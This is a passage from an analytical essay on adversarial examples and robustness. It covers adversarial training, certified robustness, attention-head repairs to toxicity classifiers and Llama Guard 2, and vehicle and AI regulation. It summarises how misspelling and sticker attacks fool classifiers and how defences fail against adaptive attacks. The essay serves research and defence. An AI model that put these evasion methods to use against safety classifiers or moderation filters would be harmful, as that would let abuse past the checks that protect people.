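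The studies did not test text classifiers either, and some of the theory is hard to apply to text. The formula for errors in noise requires a distance and a bell curve, and neither has an obvious equivalent for words. The idea of non-robust features is easier to apply, because the attacker's allowed changes can be misspellings instead of small shifts in pixels. Perspective, for example, seemed to rely on the usual spelling of insults. That spelling is a useful sign of abuse, but a commenter can change it and readers will still recognize the insult.

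Language models can also benefit greatly from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The directions for those tokens must overlap, but these experiments don't show whether that overlap is why a misspelling or a synonym fools a text classifier.

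## What makes a network harder to fool?

Training a network on attacks makes it harder to fool, but it also makes the network less accurate on ordinary inputs and reliably protects only against the kinds of change used in training. Some other defences offer a mathematical guarantee against very small changes, and others compare the network's answer with other evidence. None of these defences requires knowing why the network fails. Furniturewala and Zubiaga instead looked for the internal parts of toxicity classifiers that an attack exploits and switched those parts off.

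### Training on attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until the average loss on the training examples is small. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes the defender wants to withstand, such as all changes of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimum outside is the defender's. Training alternates between them:

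1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find a change within $S$ that makes the loss on each picture as large as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered pictures.
4. Take the next batch and attack again, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer work.

The second step takes a lot of computing. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares several training methods, three of which use a ten-step attack. Each attack step adds a gradient calculation, so each update takes roughly eleven times as much computing as an ordinary one.

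If the loss were small for every change in $S$, no attack within $S$ could succeed. But projected gradient descent can miss the worst change, so a low loss in training doesn't rule out a successful attack. In 2017, a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and his co-authors classified 46% of the pictures correctly under their strongest attack. They also found that a network needs much more capacity to resist attacks than to classify ordinary pictures.

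The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition both suggest that making a network harder to fool should lower its accuracy somewhat. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, ignoring the fragile measurement protected the classifier but reduced its accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 15 points. Gorton and Lewis add that a network with less superposition can represent fewer features.

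### What robustness costs

Papers on adversarial training usually leave out how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected that figure, or the nearest available one, for nearly all of the 186 models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers trained to resist attack. The table gives the most robust model in each category and the average accuracy lost by models with an exact match.

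| Pictures and permitted change | Best model, ordinary pictures | Best model, attacked pictures | Average loss on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 of 255 levels per pixel | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per pixel | 75.1% | 44.8% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per pixel | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

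Networks have become harder to fool, but slowly. On the test in the first row, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.0%, and the best model of late 2020 scored 65.9%. When Bunzel examined the leaderboard, its newest model dated from 2024, so these results may not include the best current methods. The best ImageNet model still misclassified more than a third of the attacked pictures, even though the permitted change was less than 2% of the range from black to white.

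Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs are attacks, adversarial training costs $c$ points on ordinary inputs, and it raises accuracy on attacked ones from zero to $r$. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall if

$$q > \frac{c}{c+r}.$$

The ImageNet models lose an average of 8.5 points of accuracy on ordinary pictures and get 46.7% of attacked pictures right, so attacks would have to make up more than 15% of the inputs before these models made fewer errors overall than an ordinary network. Nobody has confirmed an adversarial attack on a public road, so a carmaker that counted all errors equally would do better with the ordinary network. If an error under attack were a hundred times as bad as an ordinary one, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. Comment filters face attacks far more often, so the case for accepting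 lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is stronger for them.

### Why a defence must face new attacks

A defence can appear to work because it blocks the method used to test it. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before the network receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attack fails, although the network is still sensitive to changes big enough to reach the next level. An attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate the gradient as if it weren't there, then make changes of that size.

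Yan and Yin describe an adaptive attack as one by someone who knows the defence and sets out to circumvent it. Many published defences have failed against such attacks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks had later broken most of the proposals that lacked a formal guarantee.

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In late 2020, four published defences on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard got less than 2% of attacked pictures right, and one scored 0.00%, the same as a network with no defence. Changing a network's internal layers did not guarantee success either. A method that restricted how the hidden layers represent pictures scored 0.28%, and one that kept only the strongest activations in each layer scored 18.50%.

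*RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures from the original publications. But AutoAttack is a standard test, so a new defence could be tuned to pass it. The organisers therefore invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are slow to design and must be tailored to each defence.

### Proving that small changes cannot matter

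Certified robustness avoids this contest by proving that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and his co-authors analysed, can do this for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. In symbols, the smoothed classifier $g$ turns the original classifier $f$ into

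$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big),$$

where $\eta$ is bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. If the top answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no change with a straight-line distance below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the result. With noise of 0.25 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.33 and −2.33, so the certified radius is $0.125 \times 4.65 = 0.58$.

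The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how many votes can change. For two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change $\delta$, where the probability of the top answer falls to

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

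In the example, a change of 0.5 could reduce the probability from 99% to 63%, which is still a majority, and a change of 0.58 could reduce it to 50%. Ford and colleagues used essentially the same formula to estimate how close the nearest error is for an ordinary network. With smoothing, the formula gives a distance within which no error can occur.

Nobody can calculate the probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates them from a sample. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) gives the usual settings as 100,000 noisy copies per picture and a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same answer, we could be confident only that $p_A$ is above 0.99993, which certifies a radius of about 0.95 with noise of 0.25.

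Certifying every frame from a camera that records 30 frames a second would take three million runs of the network each second this way. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that the computation and the remaining chance of a false certificate make smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. It instead presents networks designed to limit how fast their scores can change. For example, if no score can change by more than 1 per unit of distance and the top score leads the next by 0.6, any change to the input smaller than 0.3 leaves the answer the same. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certificates almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, but it replaces the network with a locally linear approximation, and errors in that approximation could weaken the guarantee.

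Smoothing reduces accuracy too. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, and accuracy on unaltered ones was 67%. At a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%.

### Stickers and synonyms

Within a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A sticker that changes 1,000 pixels by half the range each moves the image a distance of $0.5 \times \sqrt{1000} = 15.8$, about 27 times the radius in the example. Certifying that distance with smoothing would require noise so strong that the sign would probably be unreadable. Text has no such radius, because a paraphrase replaces whole words.

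Patch certificates assume that the attacker can cover only a limited area of the picture but can put any pattern there. In one simple design, the classifier labels each narrow vertical band of the picture separately, then chooses the label with the most votes. Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, each band is 20 wide, and a band starts at every column, wrapping round at the edge. A sticker 10 pixels wide can touch at most $10 + 20 - 1 = 29$ bands. If "stop sign" beats "speed limit" by 150 votes to 60, the sticker can at worst move 29 votes from one to the other, making the result 121 to 89, so no pattern on the sticker can change the answer.

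A second sticker elsewhere on the sign could double the number of votes at risk and reverse the result, and the Eykholt attack used several separate stickers. Each band also shows only a small part of the sign, which makes ordinary mistakes more likely. A certificate for a cropped sign doesn't prove that a car will find the sign in the full scene.

A word-substitution certificate proves that a classifier's label stays the same no matter how many words an attacker replaces with synonyms from a permitted list. The proof is easy if the classifier just adds up a score for each word, because a program can find the most damaging replacement for each word separately and add up the effects. For a 20-word review with 50 synonyms per word, this takes 1,000 checks instead of about $10^{34}$.

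In a deep network the words affect one another, so the program has to calculate the range of values that the substitutions could produce at each layer. These ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a text even when no substitution could change its classification. The certificate also doesn't cover a dot inside an insult or a reworded sentence unless the list of substitutions includes such edits, and people invent new spellings faster than anyone could add them.

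### Checking against other evidence

A car can check what a network finds in a single frame against other sensors, a map or earlier frames. As the earlier example of two sensors showed, requiring agreement makes false obstacles harder to create but real ones easier to hide.

Checks across time involve a similar choice. If a car ignored anything that appeared for less than half a second, it would reject the 0.42-second phantom that fooled a Tesla. But at 25 mph it would travel 5.6 metres before responding to a real child. An attacker who knew the rule could also leave the phantom up for longer, and the rule wouldn't stop a sticker, which stays in place for the whole approach. With spatial memorization, the car does the opposite and keeps a sign in memory after a single detection.

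A stronger check uses facts about the object that the attacker can't easily fake. A sign of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 75 cm wide spans 25 pixels at 30 metres and 50 at 15 metres. If another sensor measures the distance, the car can reject a much larger stop sign pictured on a billboard, but not a poster printed at the right size.

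Websites can also check an account's earlier submissions. ToxicTrap, the attack on toxicity classifiers by Bespalov and colleagues, needed about 50 queries per comment, so a site could block an account that submits dozens of nearly identical drafts. That wouldn't stop Kurita and colleagues' attack, which made its changes without querying the classifier.

### Finding the vulnerable attention heads

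Furniturewala and Zubiaga wanted to know which parts of a toxicity classifier an attack uses. They examined attention heads, the parallel units in each layer of a language model that move information between words. BERT and RoBERTa each have 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. The researchers trained both models on two datasets: Jigsaw, which contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups that GPT-3 generated. They attacked the four resulting classifiers and searched for the heads involved:

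1. Collect the altered texts that fooled the classifier.
2. Set one head's output to zero, run the texts again and record how the loss changes.
3. Restore that head and repeat the test with each of the others.
4. Do the same with ordinary, unaltered texts.

If switching off an attention head raises the loss on ordinary texts, the classifier needs that head. If switching it off lowers the loss on attacked texts, the head was helping the attack succeed. Leaving the most vulnerable heads switched off repairs the classifier without retraining.

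For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, switching off one head in the seventh layer raised accuracy on the attacked texts by 70.4 points, from 0.2% to 70.6%. For BERT, switching off one head raised it by 50.5 points, and switching off five raised it by 84.9. On ToxiGen, switching off a single head raised accuracy by only about 23.5 points in either model. The researchers also chose heads using half of the attacked texts and tested them on the other half, and the results differed by less than one point.

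They then compared the two-head version of the repair with two kinds of retraining. Their version of adversarial training moves the numbers that represent each word one step along the gradient. Data augmentation adds one attacked text to the training set for every three ordinary ones. The table gives accuracy on attacked texts, with accuracy on ordinary texts in brackets.

| Classifier | No defence | Two heads off | Adversarial training | Data augmentation |
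|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 0.0% (94.9%) | 66.0% (94.7%) | 42.7% (95.0%) | 65.8% (88.7%) |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 0.0% (94.5%) | 73.1% (93.9%) | 69.0% (94.9%) | 59.1% (83.6%) |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 0.2% (82.3%) | 29.1% (81.4%) | 35.0% (83.2%) | 45.3% (82.9%) |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 0.0% (86.2%) | 29.8% (85.5%) | 38.7% (86.9%) | 58.9% (86.5%) |

Switching off heads gave the best results on Jigsaw and the worst on ToxiGen, where data augmentation did best. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute this difference to how each classifier recognises toxicity. The Jigsaw classifier relies heavily on one head, which the attack exploits. The ToxiGen classifier relies on many heads, so switching off one or two helps less.

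They use the same idea to explain why adversarial training was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked texts fell from 69.0% after one pass through the training data to 12.4% after the second, and the table reports the best pass. They think, but didn't test, that the gradient runs mostly through the dominant head, so training makes the classifier rely too much on that head. Image classifiers can have a similar problem, called robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack peaks and then drops as training continues. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports it for CIFAR-10, where nobody has attributed it to a single attention head.

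### Did the repair work?

The Jigsaw results look much weaker once you separate the two kinds of error. As with BERT, most of the successful attacks on RoBERTa, at least 1,832 of 2,415 (76%), made a harmless comment look toxic. A program that called every comment harmless would therefore get at least 76% of the attacked comments right, along with 92% of the ordinary ones, since 92% of those were harmless. RoBERTa with two heads switched off got 73.1% of the attacked comments and 93.9% of the ordinary ones right.

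The repaired classifier is a little more useful than that, because it still catches some toxic comments. But the head that mattered most to the attack also mattered most for recognising toxicity in ordinary comments. Switching it off reduced RoBERTa's accuracy from 79.9% to 68.3% on a test set that was half toxic.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the share of toxic comments in the test. With two heads switched off, RoBERTa lost 1.7 points on ordinary comments when 10% were toxic and 36.9 points when 90% were. Over the same range, the gain on attacked comments fell from 87.1 points to 9.9. They take the growing loss on ordinary comments as confirmation that the heads detect toxicity. It also shows that the small loss in their main comparison, 0.6 points, depends on a test set in which 92% of the comments were harmless.

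The results at the five toxic shares tested lie almost exactly on a straight line, so extending the line gives an estimate of the effect on purely harmless or purely toxic texts. The next table lists these estimates for all four classifiers. They do not appear in the paper.

| Classifier, two heads off | Gain on attacked harmless texts | Gain on attacked toxic texts | Loss on ordinary toxic texts |
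|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 74 points | 0 points | 21 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 97 points | 0 points | 41 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 34 points | 13 points | 2 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 26 points | 40 points | none (gains 1 point) |

On Jigsaw, the repair recovered almost none of the toxic comments that the attack had disguised, and it made the classifier miss many more undisguised toxic comments than before. A site that wanted to catch abuse would be worse off with the repair. The repair might still help a site worried about people using small edits to get harmless comments removed, but few people have a reason to do that.

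The headline figures for ToxiGen are less impressive, but the results are better evidence for the method because switching off heads recovered both toxic and harmless texts with little downside. In RoBERTa, it recovered more of the toxic texts than the harmless ones. The gains on ToxiGen were uneven, ranging from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for statements about Native Americans.

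### Old attacks on a repaired model

After switching off some of each classifier's heads, the researchers tested it on texts designed to fool the original version, including the half they had held back. The old attacks often stopped working, but the paper does not report any new attacks on the repaired classifiers. An attacker with the new model's weights could search again for changes that exploit the remaining heads.

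The experiments with Llama Guard 2, which had no special defence, show that testing a model with old attacks can be misleading. When the researchers gave it ToxiGen texts that had fooled BERT or RoBERTa, between 8% and 15% made it switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Attacks aimed directly at Llama Guard 2 succeeded 80% of the time.

Switching off one of Llama Guard 2's 1,024 attention heads raised accuracy on the attacked texts from 3.3% to 40.6%, and switching off five raised it only to 43.5%. The ten heads most involved in the attack did not overlap with the ten most important for ordinary texts, which gives some reason to hope that the repair would do less damage than it did on Jigsaw. According to the paper's abstract, the loss on ordinary texts is at most 0.6 points, but according to its limitations section, the researchers had not yet measured that loss for Llama Guard 2.

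Bespalov and colleagues ran a more demanding test of adversarial training. They retrained the classifier on altered toxic comments that had fooled it, then attacked it again. They report that it resisted better, even against kinds of attack it had not been trained on. In one example, replacing a word in an insult had cut the toxicity score to almost zero, but the retrained classifier scored the same altered text at 87%. Researchers could run the same kind of test on a classifier with some heads switched off, but they would also need to check how many ordinary toxic comments it still catches.

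### Driving systems

No comparable study appears to have located and repaired the parts of a car's perception network that an attack exploits. The nearest work on images tests general classifiers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) strengthens some internal activations and weakens others. Adding this method to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a combination of attacks by 5 points, but modestly lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures. The evaluation included AutoAttack, so the gain doesn't rest only on old adversarial examples. Still, a gain on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the method would help a network that has to find signs in traffic.

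A similar study of a car's network would need its weights, which manufacturers keep secret, and attacks that work on it. Open-source driving software would be an easier place to start. If switching off part of a detector stopped it from reporting stop signs that aren't there, the researchers would also need to check that it still reported real ones, to avoid the problem with the Jigsaw repair.

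## Does a decision to deploy need to know why networks fail?

A carmaker can legally get a car approved, and a website can legally run a comment filter, without explaining why the network inside makes mistakes. The rules mostly require evidence that the company looked for risks, tested for them and keeps monitoring after release. It is unclear how far this evidence covers inputs designed to cause a failure.

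### Rules for cars

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera misses a pedestrian in glare. The manufacturer has to use analysis and testing to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. Under it, the manufacturer analyses the possible threats and assembles a "cybersecurity case" to show that it has dealt with them.

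An altered stop sign fits neither standard well. The alteration is deliberate, so the first standard doesn't cover it, and it doesn't touch the car's electronics, which are the main concern of the second. Binding law has the same problem. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which the EU applies to new vehicles, defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign threatens no component. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the threats listed in an annex "and other relevant threats", and sticker attacks would be hard to call irrelevant after almost a decade of published examples. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a 2024 supplement that improved the regulation's examples of spoofing.

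To get approval under Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its system of managing cyber risks, valid for up to three years. The authority then checks the manufacturer's risk assessment and test results on paper and tests a sample of the security measures on a vehicle, concentrating on risks that the assessment rated as high. If the manufacturer rates altered signs as a low risk, the authority is therefore less likely to test the vehicle against them.

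In *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility*, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues examined these gaps for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the car-parts supplier ZF. They concluded that the traditional standards, including Regulation 155 and both ISO standards above, contain no specific guidance for AI systems. They say the same of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which seems too sweeping, since UL 4600 has a section on machine learning. But it sets no pass mark for a network under attack, and instead requires a safety case, a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each claim.

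Their paper dates from 2023, when ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, was still in development. The specification has since been published, and it also relies on a reasoned argument backed by evidence. Neither document makes approval depend on a mechanistic account (an explanation of a network's errors in terms of its internal parts) that is precise enough to predict which inputs will cause errors.

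### The new UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for self-driving cars, which centre on the safety case. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible test environments, evidence that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitoring after release.

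UN Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, while the parallel Global Technical Regulation, which covers the United States and China among others, is a template that each country may adopt. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 was still a draft in a United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

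*UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington's Inside Global Tech, explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. If authorities doubt the evidence, they may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

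An altered stop sign is an adversarial example only if a person can still read it, so a car that drives through one has done worse than a careful human driver would. Whether this counts against the car depends on what the safety case has to cover. Inside Global Tech describes the test as coverage of "reasonably foreseeable conditions". An authority could decide that a stickered sign is one of these conditions, or that vandalism aimed at cars is too rare to include.

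The regulations cover only systems that perform the whole driving task, at least in some conditions. They exclude driver assistance, including Tesla's FSD and the sign recognition in all the production cars that researchers have fooled. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* also describes a reportable cyber security incident as a threat to a safety-relevant control unit, and it is again doubtful whether a sticker would qualify.

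The United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) sought public comment on the draft template, including its requirement for a valid safety case. Each country still has to adopt the text through its own process. NHTSA has since begun to update its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until July 2027.

### Should regulators look inside the network?

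Regulators are already debating a version of this question. Some newer cars use end-to-end driving, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to choosing an action. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told the UN working group in October 2026 that these systems are black boxes, so their decisions are hard to see and the cause of an accident is hard to find. Japan proposed that the group consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

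The same month, the Netherlands instead proposed regulating AI through a management system that covers a company's data, model development, testing and updates. This would avoid AI test procedures for each product and a new approval each time a model changes.

The Dutch approach has a practical advantage, because companies update their networks often and an explanation of last month's weights may not apply to this month's. But a company can follow every process correctly and still ship a network that a sticker can fool, since the best available training methods leave networks vulnerable. A process audit would usefully establish that the company looked for the weakness, but not whether the network has it. The working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

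### The EU AI Act and the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and it names adversarial examples, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", among the attacks to guard against. The provider must take measures against them "where appropriate" and document those measures. Providers assess many high-risk systems themselves and outside bodies assess others, but neither kind of assessment requires an explanation of why these inputs fool the model.

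Article 15 barely applies to cars, because the Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle approval rules and only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new ones. The existing approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, already require manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks. Where Article 15 does apply directly, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

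Ordinary comment moderation isn't on the Act's high-risk list. It falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires all but small platforms to publish reports on their moderation, including indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. The error-rate requirement doesn't mention adversarial inputs. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by language and assess how deliberate manipulation affects the risks their service creates.

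A published error rate can easily miss evasion. Suppose a platform's filter removes 100,000 comments, and moderators restore 1,000 of them after appeals. If the platform counts only restored comments as errors, it will report a 1% error rate. That figure would be the same whether ten abusive comments got past the filter or 50,000 did. To measure evasion, the platform would need people to read a random sample of the comments the filter let through.

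### A fragile network passes an explanation test

Alagarswamy and colleagues went further than existing law by proposing that auditors ask for explanations of a model's decisions, so that the auditors can compare how the network works with how its designers meant it to work. This is one of their 50 requirements, and they rate it "highly recommended" at all four of the car industry's risk levels.

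They tried out three of the requirements on a traffic sign classifier, a ResNet-18 they had trained on 43 classes of German signs. The pictures easily met the data requirement, which was that the training and test sets be independent. For the worst-case requirement, they set a pass mark of 90% accuracy. The classifier failed both tests, scoring 79% on pictures with simulated heavy rain and 21% under a projected gradient descent attack. The pass mark and the size of the attack were only examples, and the researchers note that attacks on real objects would be a more important test than changes to pixels.

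For the explanation requirement, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. The designers intended the classifier to rely on a sign's symbol, colour or shape. The researchers looked at heat maps for 60 pictures of each class, found that the important areas were in the middle of the picture, where the sign is, and passed the classifier.

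So a network that got four out of five attacked pictures wrong passed the explanation test. These results are consistent because a heat map shows which parts of a picture the network uses, but not which patterns it uses there. A fragile pattern that people can't see may be on the face of the sign itself. The test could catch a classifier that recognised signs by the trees behind them, which is a real fault. But a regulator who required "an explanation" without specifying what it had to predict could receive heat maps that don't show whether an attack would fool the network.

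### What road testing can prove

Could a company skip the explanation and just drive enough miles? Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, worked out how many miles that would take in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If an automated car has a true rate of $R$ deaths per mile, the chance that it drives $n$ miles without a death is about $e^{-Rn}$. To be 95% confident that the rate is no worse than the human one, the testers need that chance to be at most 5% when $R$ equals the human rate:

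$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{R} = \frac{3.0}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover the required distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it isn't worse, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

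These distances are easier to cover than they were in 2016. A fleet of 3,000 taxis that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 275 million miles in two and a half years. But the fleet would be carrying passengers all that time, so the proof would come after the decision to deploy. Companies also send new deep learning models to their cars over the air, as *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes, and strictly speaking, the miles driven with the old model don't prove anything about the new one.

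Safety can be tested over fewer miles by counting events that are more common than deaths. Testing a car against Kalra and Paddock's injury rate, 77 per 100 million miles, requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. Near misses are more common still. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best measure, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, meaning it would rank a random crash as riskier than a random piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. A company could use such a measure to detect a bad update long before anybody died.

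### Why miles don't cover an adversary

None of this bounds what happens when someone chooses the input. Write $\ell(x) = 1$ if the car fails in situation $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Road testing estimates the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(x)\big],$$

where $D$ is the mix of situations that ordinary traffic produces. An attacker is interested in

$$\max_{x \in S}\ \ell(x),$$

where $S$ is the set of situations he is able to create. If there is a single failure anywhere in $S$ and he can find it, the maximum is 1, however small the average.

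Suppose that a particular arrangement of stickers makes the car miss a stop sign, and that this arrangement would occur by chance on one sign in a trillion. If the car passes one sign per mile, the chance of encountering the arrangement in a 275-million-mile test is about 1 in 3,600. The test will almost certainly not reveal the failure, even though an attacker can print the stickers in an afternoon.

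A fleet's good safety record in real traffic is evidence that attacks haven't caused many deaths so far, because those deaths would show up in the record. But the number of attacks depends on how people behave, and unlike the amount of fog on the roads, which will be much the same next year, it could jump as soon as someone posts a working design online.

Planned attacks on a test track can show that a car resists the attack designs the testers thought of, and a car that fails these tests shouldn't be deployed. But passing them doesn't show that the car would resist a design nobody tried.

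### The argument for requiring an explanation

The case for making deployment wait for a mechanistic account can be laid out in steps:

1. A system that can kill people should go into use only if there is good reason to expect it to fail rarely in the situations it will meet.
2. Those situations include some that people have designed to make it fail.
3. Tests alone can't provide good reason to expect few failures there, because an attacker can use inputs that nobody tested.
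4. An account of the mechanism could provide that reason, and nothing else can.
5. Nobody has such an account for the networks now in cars.
6. Therefore these networks shouldn't yet go into use where their errors can kill.

Premise 5 is true today, because even the best-supported explanations come from toy models and image classifiers. Premise 3 follows from the difference between an average and a maximum. The other two steps of the argument are easier to dispute.

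Premise 2 is a prediction about people, and so far no attack on public roads has been confirmed. If attacks stay that rare, waiting for an explanation could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Over 10 billion miles a year, human drivers would kill about 109 people, and a fleet with half their death rate per mile would kill about 55. Each year of waiting would then mean about 54 more deaths, and attacks would have to kill more people than that every year to make the wait worthwhile. This calculation assumes that someone has already shown the fleet to be twice as safe, which takes billions of miles of driving to do with any precision. But if the safety advantage is real and attacks are few, the argument's conclusion is wrong.

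Premise 4 is too strong. Certified robustness provides a guarantee without explaining why the network is fragile. Existing certificates are too narrow to cover stickers on road signs, but that is a limit of current methods. A second sensor may also make the failure harmless, whatever its cause.

### Medicines work without an explanation

Regulators approve medicines on evidence from trials and don't require an explanation of how the drug works. Bayer sold aspirin from 1899, but John Vane didn't show how it reduces pain and inflammation until 1971. Withholding it from patients until then would have been hard to justify. By the same standard, a self-driving car's camera system could arguably be deployed on the strength of its test results, without an explanation of why its network fails.

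The usual reply to the comparison with aspirin is that an attacker can search for inputs that make a network fail, and a drug trial faces no such opponent. Trial results seem to apply to later aspirin users because those users resemble the patients in the trial, but inputs chosen by an attacker lack that resemblance to the ones used in testing.

Antibiotics make a closer comparison, because bacteria adapt. Doctors used penicillin widely from the 1940s, about two decades before biochemists worked out in detail how it stops bacteria from building their walls. It saved many lives in that time, but resistance also spread. Some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillins. Once chemists knew this, they found a compound that blocks the enzyme, and doctors now prescribe it together with a penicillin. On this analogy, regulators don't need to know why a network fails before they first approve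 it. That knowledge becomes valuable once attackers start adapting, and it would be unwise to begin looking for it only then.

### Redundancy can contain errors

Aircraft and power stations rely on parts that sometimes fail, so their designers add backups that are unlikely to fail at the same time. Designers of self-driving cars can do the same by using several kinds of sensor. If the lidar detects something solid ahead, the car can brake even if nobody knows why the camera missed it.

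This is a good answer when the failures are independent. If two channels each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times and the misses are independent, both fail together once in a million times. If just 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both channels, they fail together about once in 90,000 times, which is eleven times as often. An attacker who targets both channels tries to create such a shared cause. The manufacturer needs to know something about why each channel fails to claim that the two won't fail together.

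Deciding to deploy a network that has a backup may not require knowing much about why the network fails. Two networks trained on similar pictures could well share a weakness. But a camera network has little in common with a simple radar check that brakes for anything large and close, and an engineer can see that without understanding the network. Redundancy therefore weakens the case for an explanation most when the backup is simple and works differently.

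Reading a stop sign is harder to back up, because radar can't read. A map that records where the stop signs are would help, as long as it is up to date. Where no independent check exists, the company still has the choice of limiting what the network's answer can do, for example by letting a sign lower the car's speed but not raise it. That rule would have stopped the taped "35" sign from speeding up a Tesla, and it doesn't depend on any theory of adversarial examples. (It would do nothing about a hidden stop sign.)

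This leaves a narrower argument, which I find more convincing than the original. A company needs to know how the failure happens for any function where a wrong answer from one network can cause a crash, with no separate check or limit on the car's response to prevent it.

### Explanations may be partial

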